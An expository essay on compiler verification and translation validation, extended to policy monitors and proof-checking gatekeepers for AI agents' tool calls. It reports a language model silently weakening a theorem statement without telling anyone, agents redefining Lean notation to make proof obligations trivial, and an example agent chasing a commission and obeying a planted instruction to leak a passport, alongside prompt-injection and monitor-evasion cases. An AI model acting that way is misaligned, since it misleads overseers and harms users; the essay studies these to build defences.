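If S can go wrong, this formula guarantees nothing about T. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) mentions a case from Native Client, Google's software for confining untrusted code. After a routine rewrite, the program shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which C leaves undefined. As a result, the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing, which the formula permits because the source program did not meet the condition "S safe".

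For programs that meet the condition, if every behaviour of S satisfies a specification, then so does every behaviour of T, because T has no behaviours that S lacks. One proof about the compiler therefore covers any specification of observable behaviour, including a safety policy.

### A simulation proof in two lines

CompCert's proof treats programs as deterministic, so each has only one behaviour for given inputs. The proof then only needs to show that the compiled program T has the same behaviour as the source program S whenever S doesn't go wrong. It can do this by following S one step at a time and showing that T matches each step.

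Take a program that adds a fee to an amount and prints the total:

| Line | Source | Compiled code | What must match before this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total = amount + fee` | `r1 := r1 + r2` | amount = r1 and fee = r2 |
| 2 | `print(total)` | `print r1` | total = r1 |

The compiler has put `amount` in r1 and `fee` in r2. It reuses r1 for `total` because the program doesn't need `amount` again.

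The last column defines a simulation relation, written s ~ t, between states of the source program and states of the compiled one. The proof has to show that the two programs start in matching states, and that every step keeps them matched and produces the same output:

If s ~ t and s goes to s′ with output o, then t goes to some t′ with output o, and s′ ~ t′.

Line 1 starts with the assumption that amount = r1 and fee = r2. The source sets `total` to amount + fee, and the compiled code sets r1 to r1 + r2, which is the same number. Neither program prints anything on this line. Now total = r1, as line 2 requires, so both programs print the same number and stop. With an amount of 900 and a fee of 10 they print 910, but the argument works for any values. It depends on "+" having the same meaning in both languages, so CompCert's semantics of C defines the result of a signed sum that overflows,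 which the C standard leaves undefined.

The difficult part is choosing the relation. If it required amount = r1 throughout, the proof would fail after line 1, when r1 holds 910. Leroy requires a match only for variables whose current value the program may still use. If a third line printed `amount`, both `amount` and `total` would have to equal r1 before line 2. The proof would correctly fail, because the compiled program would print 910 twice.

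CompCert's 2008 version had 14 passes, each with its own proof. If every pass preserves meaning, so does the whole sequence. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, 76% of them proofs. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran about 12% slower than the output of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, at its second optimisation level.

### What random testing found

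Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, they suspected the compiler that produced it, so they didn't need to know the correct output in advance.

This works only if each program has a single meaning. Csmith therefore has to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and make sure that a program's output doesn't depend on the 52 kinds of choice the standard leaves to the compiler. It analyses the code while generating it and inserts checks where the analysis isn't enough. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables.

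Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Developers of safety-critical software often switch optimisation off as a precaution, but 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even with it off.

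CompCert had a handful of crashes, which its theorem allows, and two more serious problems:

- Six bugs in the unverified front end silently produced wrong code. One of them made `-1 <= (1 && x)` false, although `1 && x` is always 0 or 1.
- In two other cases, CompCert generated an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's semantics of the PowerPC processor had left out this limit, so the proof couldn't reveal the error. The assembler, which turns the instructions into binary code, did catch it.

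Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith for about six CPU-years and found no wrong-code bugs in its middle part, which performs the optimisations. All the other compilers they tested had bugs there. Csmith mainly tests this part, so the result is strong evidence for the value of the proofs. The tests didn't cover everything, since Csmith at the time didn't generate floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

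Both problems were in things that CompCert's users have to trust. Leroy lists these as the semantics of the two languages, the unverified passes, the tools that turn the Rocq development into a running compiler, and Rocq itself. He worries most about the semantics and least about Rocq. About 10% of the compiler's algorithms are unverified, according to CompCert's website. The developers of TELEPERM XS, a platform that controls safety systems in nuclear plants, strictly avoid any CompCert extension that lacks a proof, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

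CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, leaves less to trust. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues verified the parser too, and proved in *CakeML* that the system prints only results that the language's semantics permits. *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, by Tan, Myreen and colleagues, describes how the developers later ran the compiler on itself inside a proof assistant, so they don't have to trust another compiler to build it. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents a systems programming language that reuses CakeML's later passes, but its theorem still guarantees the same input and output as the source program only if the compiled program has enough stack space.

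### Checking each translation

Any change to a verified compiler means redoing part of the proof, which discourages improvements. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed leaving the compiler unverified and checking each output against its source. An analyser produces either a counterexample or a proof, which a small checker then examines. The check doesn't depend on how the compiler produced the output. The method needs a common semantic framework for the source and target languages, a definition of correct implementation, and a way to prove that an output meets that definition.

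Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to GCC. His validator compares the program before and after each pass and works out the simulation relation itself. In one example, a loop calculates g × i + 3 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. GCC avoids the multiplication by keeping the current value in register r2 and adding g each time. The relation is r2 = g × i + 3. It holds at the start, when i is 0 and r2 is 3. If it holds for some i, then after the next addition r2 contains

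(g × i + 3) + g = g × (i + 1) + 3,

so it also holds for i + 1. The loop stores its results in an array, and the argument assumes that none of these writes changes g. A write past the end of the array could change it, but C leaves such a write undefined, and the validator makes the same assumption as GCC.

The validator took about as much work to build as a single compiler pass. Necula ran it while compiling GCC itself and the Linux kernel. For GCC, it failed to prove 0.01% of the conditions for reordering instructions, but 3.5% of those for eliminating repeated calculations. With some optimisations, about one function in ten caused a false alarm. Checking a pass took about four times as long as running it.

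*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) makes the opposite trade-off for LLVM. It avoids false alarms as far as possible but follows loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it misses some bugs, though it still found 47 new ones. Missing a bug is acceptable in a tool that helps developers improve a compiler, but a firm that guards a bank account would have to accept false alarms instead.

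Some of the LLVM bugs came from disagreements about meaning. LLVM's developers define its intermediate language in English, and the definition was vague about how one instruction treats the result of an undefined operation. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible meanings for the instruction, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones, which led to wrong code in real programs. The developers had to agree on a meaning before they could decide which parts to correct.

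A validator can have bugs too, so Leroy suggests proving the validator correct. An unverified compiler with a verified validator then gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler. CompCert uses this method to assign variables to registers. Unverified code searches for a good assignment, and a simple verified program checks that variables needing separate registers don't share one. The seL4 microkernel also relies on translation validation for its machine code, according to *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025).

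A compiler can also emit a certificate with its output, as Touchstone does. The three approaches establish different things:

| Approach | What it establishes | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the compiler once (CompCert, CakeML) | every successful run preserves meaning | both semantics, the proof assistant, any unverified parts, and the tools that build the compiler |
| Check each run (Necula, Alive2) | this output preserves the meaning of this source | both semantics and the validator |
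| Emit a certificate (Touchstone) | this output obeys a given policy | the policy, the semantics of the machine, and the checker |

Checking a certificate of this kind doesn't require a source program, because the certificate is only about the output.

### A compiler proof by a language model

Language models may greatly reduce the effort the first approach requires. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code to verify a pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for the language used to write Rocq specifications. The pass gives every intermediate result a name. Claude used as a template the proof for a closely related pass, which had taken human experts several months. It produced 7,783 lines in about 96 hours, with high-level guidance and two small manual corrections.

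The theorem covers only programs that terminate. To show that nonterminating programs still run forever after compilation, the template counts steps and requires the compiled program to take at least as many as the source program. But this pass can reduce the number of steps. A simple function call takes three steps in the source and two in the output. Claude found this counterexample, but it also removed the bound on steps from the statement without reporting the change, which made that part trivial to prove. The problem was discovered only during work on the final theorem.

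Rocq couldn't have detected this, because the proof of the weakened statement was correct. Paraskevopoulou concludes that people still have to review the statements carefully. When verifying an agent's actions, the consumer's software can avoid the problem by computing the statement itself, as in proof-carrying code.

### Does an agent compile its instructions?

An agent that turns an instruction into tool calls is a little like a compiler, but a compiler correctness theorem needs a semantics for both the source and the target, and a definition of when the target correctly implements the source. It helps to split the office assistant's work into two translations, from the request to a plan and from the plan to tool calls.

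The translation from plan to tool calls can meet these requirements. The firm can make the assistant write its plan in a small formal language, as CaMeL and Meijer's system do. The firm can also write a tool model, a formal description of the effects a tool call may have. The model of `pay` could state that a successful call sends the amount to the given account and adds the amount plus a fee of up to 10 euros to *spent*.

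Suppose the plan is to pay three invoices, for 1,800, 1,450 and 900 euros, once each and in any order. The assistant may choose any of the six possible orders, much as a C compiler may choose an order of evaluation. The simulation relation is that the invoices still open in the plan are exactly those the assistant has not paid. After it pays the 1,800 euro invoice, two remain open. If it then tries to pay that invoice again, no step of the plan matches, and the validator rejects the payment.

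A safety policy might not stop this second payment, because it goes to an approved supplier and the total with fees would be at most 3,620 euros, below the limit of 5,000. But a validator that only compares calls with the plan would approve a payment to the wrong supplier if the plan contained it. The firm therefore needs both checks.

If ordinary software carries out the plan, somebody could verify that software once, as with CompCert. That would rule out the behavior in Meijer's example, where an interpreter deletes files while handling a read. If a language model chooses the calls as it goes, the firm can validate each call.

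The validator has to approve each call before it runs, because the assistant may need the result of one call to choose the next and can't take back a payment. A compiler's output, by contrast, can wait until the check is complete. The validator also can't make the assistant finish. If the assistant stops after two payments, the validator can only report that one invoice is still open.

Sometimes one step of the plan takes several calls, such as copying a file to an archive and then deleting the original. Pnueli and colleagues had a similar problem because one step of their source language became a whole pass through a loop in C, so they compared the two programs only at the end of each pass. The firm could do the same at the end of each plan step, but it would need a safety policy for the calls in between, because the original might be deleted before the copy is complete.

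When an agent translates a request into a plan, the request has no formal semantics to compare the plan with. Leroy notes a similar difficulty with parsers, which turn program text into a structure that the rest of the compiler can use. Even defining what it means for a parser to preserve meaning is hard, because the text gets its meaning from the structure that the parser produces. A published grammar can settle which structure is right for a programming language, but no grammar determines which files a request means by "old drafts".

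A C compiler can choose any order of evaluation the standard permits, but an assistant can't resolve the ambiguity in "old drafts" the same way, because nobody has listed the permitted readings. Treating the phrase as undefined behaviour would be worse, since the assistant could then delete anything. Even with a written specification, LLVM's developers used several meanings for one instruction. Someone has to turn the request into a formal statement before anyone can prove that a plan implements it.

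Even with a semantics on both sides, it is not currently possible to verify the language model once, as was done with CompCert. CompCert's proof relies on the compiler being divided into separate passes, with a defined language between each pass and the next. A language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to divide its work into steps defined in this way. The theorem would also probably be false, because it would have to hold for every input and current models sometimes choose the wrong action. Even a successful proof about one model wouldn't apply to its successor a few months later.

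Checking each output avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how the model works. The firm can check that the tool calls preserve the plan's meaning. It can check only the parts of the request that someone has stated precisely, such as the budget. Checking those parts resembles the certificate approach, which needs a policy but no source program. Ciliberto and colleagues apply this approach to individual tool calls, so the agent can change its plan after each result without proving the whole plan in advance.

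## Writing a safety policy for an agent

Checking a tool call requires a policy to check it against. Necula and Lee could write their safety policy for packet filters in a few lines, because hardly any program has a good reason to write outside its own memory. The policy is the same whether a filter selects web traffic or email. An agent's policy would be much easier to write if some rule about actions were equally general.

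### Candidates for a universal rule

Whether an agent is overspending depends on its task. A limit of 5,000 euros suits this month's invoices, but it is far too high for a box of envelopes and probably too low for the payroll.

A list of approved recipients lasts longer, since a firm's supplier register changes little from month to month. But a recipient can be right for one task and wrong for another. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that can send email. It needs that ability when the user asks it to email Alice an update, but when the user wants a summary of unread messages, the ability mainly helps an attacker who has planted an instruction in one of them. They conclude that a policy loose enough for every task is too loose to stop attacks.

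Someone has to specify which data is secret and who may receive it, because many secrets are meant to be shown to somebody. In the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent has to send a passport to the consulate and must send it nowhere else. The more general rule "never disclose secrets" would forbid sending it at all.

A ban on irreversible deletion works better, because software can usually archive a file instead. But if a former customer asks the firm to erase her personal data, archiving it doesn't fulfil her request. Extending the ban to all irreversible actions would also rule out most emails and payments.

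One rule does seem to suit almost every task: the agent must not alter the policy, the checker or the records that the checker uses. The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) does not cover policies that allow such changes. Like memory safety, the rule protects what all other rules depend on, but it does not ensure that the agent pays the right supplier.

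The other candidates fail because the minimum access a party needs depends on its task. Security engineers try to grant only that minimum, following the principle of least privilege as described in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

The form of a rule can still be general. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) used one set of 24 rules for two large collections of programming and system-administration tasks. It set only the confidentiality labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts for each task, taking them from the task description. But descriptions leave things out. Of the 74 harmless runs that the system blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the description hadn't requested, for instance while installing a package.

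### What a monitor can enforce

Some requirements are out of reach however well someone writes them. Schneider considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program just before a step that would violate the policy. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Write p(σ) for "the run σ is acceptable". A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if three things are true:

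- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- No continuation can rescue an unacceptable partial run: if ¬p(τ), then ¬p(τσ) for every continuation σ.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps: if ¬p(σ), then ¬p(τ) for some finite beginning τ of σ.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, like the firm's budget.

"All four invoices get paid" is a liveness property. It fails the condition about continuations because later payments can still complete an unfinished run. A monitor that stopped every run with an unpaid invoice would stop the assistant before it did anything. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

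Adding a deadline doesn't help much. "All four invoices get paid by Friday" is technically a safety property, since an unpaid invoice at midnight on Friday is a definite bad event. But a monitor can't prevent that event by stopping the program, because, as Schneider notes about a similar rule, it can't stop time from passing.

A more powerful monitor could add steps of its own, such as paying the last invoice on Friday evening. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) mentions that monitors that edit a run can enforce some policies beyond safety. In the firm's case, though, somebody would have to program the monitor to do the assistant's job.

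Claude's proofs that library code always finishes don't contradict this result, because they rely on the program's text, which Schneider's kind of monitor doesn't use. An assistant that chooses each step after seeing the outcome of the previous one has no such text to analyze.

A monitor can't enforce secrecy exactly either, but for a different reason. Whether an email gives away the payroll depends partly on what the email would have contained if the payroll had been different, and that run never happened. The monitor has to enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file, which needs only one bit of memory. That rule would also prevent the office assistant from emailing anyone once it had opened an invoice. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES are a more refined version of the same compromise.

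### A limit on each payment

There are two main ways to write a policy that a monitor can enforce. Call rules list the tool calls that the agent is allowed or forbidden to make. State conditions, such as *spent* ≤ 5,000, specify what must always be true, but not which calls keep it true.

Progent uses call rules. Each one allows or forbids a tool under some condition on the call's arguments. For the office assistant, a rule might be:

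```
allow pay when account in supplier_register and amount <= 1800
```

Progent applies the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that matches no rule. These decisions are fast and easy to explain. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

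However, a rule in Progent can refer only to the arguments of the call in front of it, so it can't add up earlier payments. The firm would have to replace its budget with a limit on each payment. Suppose something else already restricts the assistant to four payments, each with a fee of up to 10 euros:

| Limit per payment (euros) | Invoices that can go through | Most that four payments can cost |
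|---|---|---|
| 1,240 | 900 and 815 | 5,000 |
| 1,800 | all four | 7,240 |

The lower limit protects the budget but blocks the two largest invoices, which together would cost at most 3,270 euros. The higher limit allows every invoice but also an overspend of 2,240 euros. Limits in between have some of both problems. Without the restriction to four payments, even the lower limit fails to protect the budget, because the assistant could pay the 900-euro invoice six times.

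### Rules with a memory

FORGE, the system built by Palumbo and colleagues, lets rules refer to what happened earlier. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, and links each event to the later events that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a small language for deriving new facts from known ones. A policy against leaks could look like this, where `:-` means "if":

```
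influenced(e) :- outside_email(e).
influenced(e) :- depends_on(e, f), influenced(f).
deny(a) :- sends_outside(a), influenced(a), has_secret(a).
```

The middle rule can apply repeatedly, so influence passes along a chain of any length. If the assistant reads a supplier's email, then opens the payroll file, and then tries to send a message to an outside address, FORGE blocks the message. If the assistant had read only the email or only the file, the message could go out.

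Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo, using the benchmark's ordinary GPT-4o agent. One was FIDES's label policy, which blocks any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the conversation. The other, their own, checks where an action's target came from and whether the user asked for the action's effect. In every row below, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

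| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7 | 14.1 |
| A model preselects the tools | 73.4 | 3.1 |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2 | 0.6 |
| FORGE with its authors' policy | 62.5 | 0.9 |

The more specific policy let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks with almost the same security. The agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it could without the policy.

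In simulated airline customer service, by contrast, FORGE raised the average success rate across three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. FORGE explains each refusal, so an agent that has tried to cancel the wrong kind of booking can correct itself. The airline also had detailed written rules, which Palumbo and colleagues could translate into Datalog. Enforcement may well be easiest in organizations that have already written such rules for their human staff.

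FORGE's guarantee depends on every relevant action passing through the monitor before it takes effect and on the recorded facts being correct. Datalog also has no built-in notion of time, so a limit such as ten emails an hour needs extra bookkeeping.

Running totals are part of the language in David and colleagues' alignment contracts. They designed these for agents that attack a client's website with permission, to find its weaknesses. A contract specifies permitted targets, allowed and forbidden kinds of action, budgets, and who may receive which information. After the actions e₁, …, eₙ, a new action e fits a budget B if

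cost(e) + cost(e₁) + … + cost(eₙ) ≤ B.

The monitor permits e only if e satisfies every clause. David and colleagues prove, and check in Lean, that the sequence of actions the monitor permits always satisfies the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The proof is a short induction. An empty sequence satisfies the contract, a refused action leaves the permitted sequence unchanged, and a permitted action has just passed the monitor's test.

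The proof is simple, so the guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that every action reaches the monitor with a correct description. The guarantee does not cover a secret hidden in the text of a permitted message. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how many legitimate actions such contracts would block.

The firm could set the cost of a payment to the amount plus 10 euros, and B to 5,000. The invoices for 1,800, 1,450 and 900 euros then go through, at a recorded cost of 4,180. The last invoice, for 815 euros, would bring the total to 4,180 + 815 + 10 = 5,005, so the monitor refuses it, even if the bank has charged no fees. This can happen because the cost function must return a value before the payment, when the fee is unknown. David and colleagues note that charging for something known only afterwards requires a separate entry in the accounts.

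### Conditions on the state

The state condition *spent* ≤ 5,000 avoids this problem because it limits the money that has left the account. If the first three fees come to 25 euros or less, the last invoice fits within the limit. Whoever writes the condition doesn't have to think about fees, the number of invoices or their order.

Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to driving. A crash is easy to recognize as a bad state, but it is much harder to list in advance all the situations in which braking, accelerating or steering would lead to one, without also forbidding a lot of safe driving. Someone writing call rules has to produce a list like that.

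Call rules and state conditions differ more in who does the reasoning, and when, than in what they can express. The author of call rules reasons once, for all cases, and each check is then quick. FORGE's median decision in the customer-service tests took less than a millisecond. With a state condition, someone has to show for each call that the condition will still be true afterwards, given a model of the tool. A rule about history can be written as a state condition if the state includes a log of all previous calls, but some requirements, such as "ask a manager before paying a new supplier", are more natural as call rules.

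### Proving that call rules are enough

A policy writer can also write call rules and then prove once that they maintain a state condition. Sistla and colleagues did this for agents that run commands on a computer. Such a command may start a program whose effects are hard to predict from the command's text, so their system, Tether, first runs the command on a disposable copy of the files. Tether translates the command's observed behavior into a sequence of simple actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and applies the policy to them. It then keeps or discards the changes.

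In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the repeat, because the copy also transferred the inventory's label to the report.

For a policy Π and a starting state S₀, the statement to prove has the form

∀a. ¬bad(exec(Π, S₀, a)),

where a is any finite sequence of actions and exec gives the state after the policy has filtered it. Sistla and colleagues proved seven statements about their 24 rules in Lean, with a language model searching for the proofs. According to one of them, data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network. This partly answers the objection about driving. The author still has to think of the right rules, but a failed proof can expose a gap before an attacker finds it.

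They tested Tether on recorded runs of programming agents:

| Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless runs blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100 | 4.7 |
| Language model as judge | 91.6 | 9.7 |
| The same judge, given Tether's policy | 89.2 | 3.5 |

The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, in an open-source version of the Auto Mode that Claude Code uses to review commands. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts because its input included only the command that started each script.

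A policy for a new setting would probably fall short of the perfect score, because a language model revised this one in several rounds after seeing how it performed on runs from the benchmarks. The 344 attacks are also limited to those that Tether can represent. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content. For example, an agent that inserts a back door into a file it is supposed to edit breaks none of the 24 rules. As with FIDES, the protection also depends on the labels being correct.

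### Who writes the policy

The kernel's designers wrote the policy for packet filters, and they knew everything it had to protect. In the firm, this knowledge is split between the security staff, who know which files are confidential, and the employee who typed the request, who knows what it requires but probably can't write Datalog. The assistant has read the request and can write Datalog, but it is the untrusted producer. If it set its own policy, it could permit itself anything, and checking its actions against that policy would prove very little.

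Shi and colleagues have a language model write the first version of the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside text. This version alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The model proposes updates as the agent learns more, but by then a planted instruction may be influencing the model. An SMT solver therefore checks whether each new policy allows any call that the old one did not. An update that allows no new calls takes effect automatically, and any other update needs approval.

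Only 6% of updates needed approval, which a busy employee might tolerate. But in the test that gave the 1.0% figure, Progent approved them all automatically to simulate a careless user. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from the model's drafts, and the solver's warnings contributed nothing. When a person reviewed the first draft and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could cause Progent's updates to relax the rules. The solver prevents unnoticed relaxations, but it cannot distinguish good restrictions from bad ones. Suppose the employee has approved payments of up to 900 euros to any account. A planted email could cause the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this update because the old policy already allowed every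 call that the new one allows. It therefore guarantees only that the agent's permissions stay within the broadest policy that somebody has approved.

NVIDIA offers a similar check for OpenShell, its software for running agents in restricted environments. Its policy prover either proves that an agent's permissions stay within a boundary the operator has set or identifies a specific action that exceeds it. A reviewer can judge one action more easily than a page of rules. A fixed boundary also prevents a series of small expansions from adding up to a large one.

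Sistla and colleagues point out that OpenShell's check covers one action at a time. A policy that lets the assistant both read the payroll and email outsiders could pass, even though the two permissions together allow a leak. Finding that problem requires a proof about whole sequences of actions, like the proofs for Tether.

Palumbo and colleagues fix FORGE's policy before the agent starts, so planted text can't influence it, but FORGE also can't adapt to a kind of task that nobody anticipated.

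The firm could combine these approaches. Its staff would write standing rules about confidential files, the supplier register and the checker itself, and a model would draft the remaining rules from each request. Progent supports such layers, and the drafted rules cannot permit a call that the standing rules forbid. If the model proposes a rule letting the assistant delete every old file with "draft" in its name, a solver can confirm that it complies with the standing rules, but the employee still has to remember that a signed contract has "draft" in its name because nobody renamed the file.

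## Agents that must prove each action safe

In Progent and FORGE, the consumer's software decides whether a call is allowed, so someone must write rules that the software can apply. In proof-carrying code, the producer supplies a proof that the code is safe, and the consumer only checks it. This arrangement can work for single requests as well as whole programs.

### Proving a right of access

Appel and Felten applied the idea of proof-carrying code to access control in 1999 and called the result proof-carrying authentication. A server normally has to work out whether a requester may read a file, which is hard when the answer depends on statements from several people. In their scheme, the requester constructs a proof that it may read the file, and the server checks the proof.

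Suppose the owner of a firm has signed a rule that anyone the head of accounts names as an accountant may read the ledger. The head of accounts has signed a statement that Ann is an accountant. Ann's computer sends the server both signed statements and a two-step proof. The first step applies the owner's rule to Ann, and the second uses the head of accounts' statement to show that she meets the rule's condition. The server checks the signatures and the two steps. It doesn't need to search for the relevant statements or have a built-in definition of an accountant.

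This kind of proof establishes who may do something, but not what will happen afterwards. If the office assistant has the right to pay suppliers, a proof of that right is as valid for the fortieth payment as for the first. Proof-Carrying Contracts (PC2), a framework published by Ciliberto and colleagues in October 2026, keeps the division of labor but changes what the agent must prove. The agent must now prove that each tool call will keep an agreed condition true.

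### The obligation

A contract in PC2 has four main ingredients:

- The state describes everything the contract is about, such as balances, bookings and sent messages.
- The constraint, C, is the condition that must hold at every moment. For the office assistant, C could be *spent* ≤ 5,000.
- The view is the part of the state that the agent can see.
- Each tool has a tool model, D. The expression D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′.

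The tool model covers the whole call, including its middle, any error or timeout, and any outside changes that happen meanwhile. It can include states that never occur, but it must not leave out one that can. The firm can therefore write a rough model of its bank without knowing how the bank's software works. For a payment of x euros, with *spent′* for the total at any point during the call, the model could be

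*spent* ≤ *spent′* ≤ *spent* + x + 10.

This covers a payment that the bank refuses, a fee that arrives a moment after the payment, and every fee up to 10 euros.

The obligation is the statement that the agent must prove before the call may run. For a call with input i and a view v, it is

∀s. (View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) ⇒ [ (∃s′. D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)) ].

In words, the model must allow at least one outcome from every state that satisfies the constraint and looks like v to the agent, and all outcomes it allows from those states must satisfy the constraint.

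The agent may assume C(s) because earlier checks have kept the constraint true. Without this assumption, an assistant that can't see the total couldn't prove that even opening an email is safe, since the firm might already have overspent.

Enabledness is the requirement that at least one outcome exists. Suppose the model of `pay` covers only positive amounts, and the assistant requests a payment of −900 euros. The model then allows no outcomes, so every outcome is trivially safe. Without enabledness, the assistant could get approval for any call the model didn't cover.

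The firm can also use enabledness to add its own rules. If the model of `pay` covers only accounts in the supplier register, a payment to any other account is not enabled, so no proof of its obligation exists.

The obligation is derived by working backwards from what must be true afterwards, like Necula and Lee's verification condition. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe check with the same tool models and the same view can be more permissive. In their travel contract, the budget for a three-night trip is 2,000 euros. A fixed limit of 600 euros a night would protect the budget, but it would forbid spending 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the others, a total of only 1,900. In PC2, the agent can book the expensive night first and then prove that each later booking still fits the budget.

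A safe fixed rule can still supply proofs. Once someone has proved that a rule protects the constraint, as Sistla and colleagues did for Tether's rules, an agent can cite that result to prove the obligation for any call the rule allows.

### The fourth invoice

The office assistant has paid the invoices for 1,800, 1,450 and 900 euros, and wants to pay the last one, for 815. Whether it can prove the obligation depends on the fees so far:

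| Fee on each earlier payment (euros) | Spent so far | Highest total after the fourth payment | Does a proof exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,180 | 4,180 + 815 + 10 = 5,005 | no |
| 4 | 4,162 | 4,162 + 815 + 10 = 4,987 | yes |

In the first case, the obligation requires every total from 4,180 to 5,005 to be at most 5,000. This is false, so no prover can prove it. A fee of up to 5 euros would have kept the total within the limit, but the assistant can't know the fee in advance. It could instead pay 810 euros now, for a worst-case total of exactly 5,000, or ask the employee for a larger budget.

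In the second case, the proof is a line of arithmetic that Lean's existing automation can find.

Whether the assistant can prove a payment safe also depends on its view. Suppose the firm shows it only the remaining budget, rounded down to a multiple of 100 euros. With 4,162 euros spent, 838 remain and the assistant sees 800. The total spent could be anywhere from 4,101 to 4,200, so the worst case after the payment is 4,200 + 825 = 5,025, which exceeds the 5,000 budget. The assistant can no longer prove that the payment is safe, even though it is. Hiding information from an agent may protect secrets, but it also reduces what the agent can do.

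The second case works only if the state records the fees the bank actually charged. Ciliberto and colleagues develop an example payment ledger that instead reserves the maximum cost of each payment before the payment goes out, and never lowers the entry, because a charge can arrive late. Like the budget in an alignment contract, such a ledger would block the fourth invoice whatever the earlier fees were. To count only 4,162 euros as spent, the firm needs a fee from the bank that can't increase later.

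### The Airlock

The gatekeeper in PC2 is a program called the Airlock. It holds the passwords and anything else the contract protects, and the agent has no other way to act on them. A contract runs as follows:

1. The Airlock reads the state and publishes the view.
2. The agent chooses a tool and an input, and sends them with a proof.
3. The Airlock computes the obligation itself and checks whether the proof establishes it.
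4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes exactly that call, once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.
5. The Airlock reads the state again and takes a control step, in which it can wait, correct a problem or end the contract.

Control steps continue while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must also allow for a limited number of them before the call runs. They are necessary because some states get worse without any action by the agent. Suppose an agent may spend 100 euros on cloud computing, its jobs cost 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The constraint must then keep 10 euros in reserve for stopping the jobs. In general, with a bill of b, a rate of r and a stopping time of h, it is

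b + r × h ≤ 100.

If control steps are one minute apart, the Airlock can wait only while b is at most 88 euros. Above that, it has to stop the jobs, because another minute of waiting could use part of the reserve.

Computing the obligation safely takes care in Lean because users can define their own notation. A submission could redefine a symbol so that the text of the obligation means "true", which has a trivial proof. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited notation this way in a system that accepted Lean proofs. Their remedy is to build the obligation directly in Lean's core language, where user-defined notation has no effect. They also suggest requiring several independent checkers to all accept a proof, so that the result is reliable if at least one checker is sound.

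### An agent with a commission

In the travel contract, the Airlock deals with an agent that has interests of its own. A family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Under the constraint, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, disclose the passport only to the consulate, and book only a hotel with a recorded rating of at least 7. The ratings come from a model and prompt that both sides fixed when they signed.

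In the example session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the obligation is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns the same number. The agent then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros.

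Next the agent downloads its email, which contains a planted instruction to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to comply, and the Airlock rejects the call because the address doesn't belong to the consulate. The Airlock hasn't detected the prompt injection or the commission, and it doesn't need to. But the contract doesn't require the best choice, so the Airlock would have allowed a booking at the Belvedere if the hotel had been rated 7, even with a better and cheaper hotel next door.

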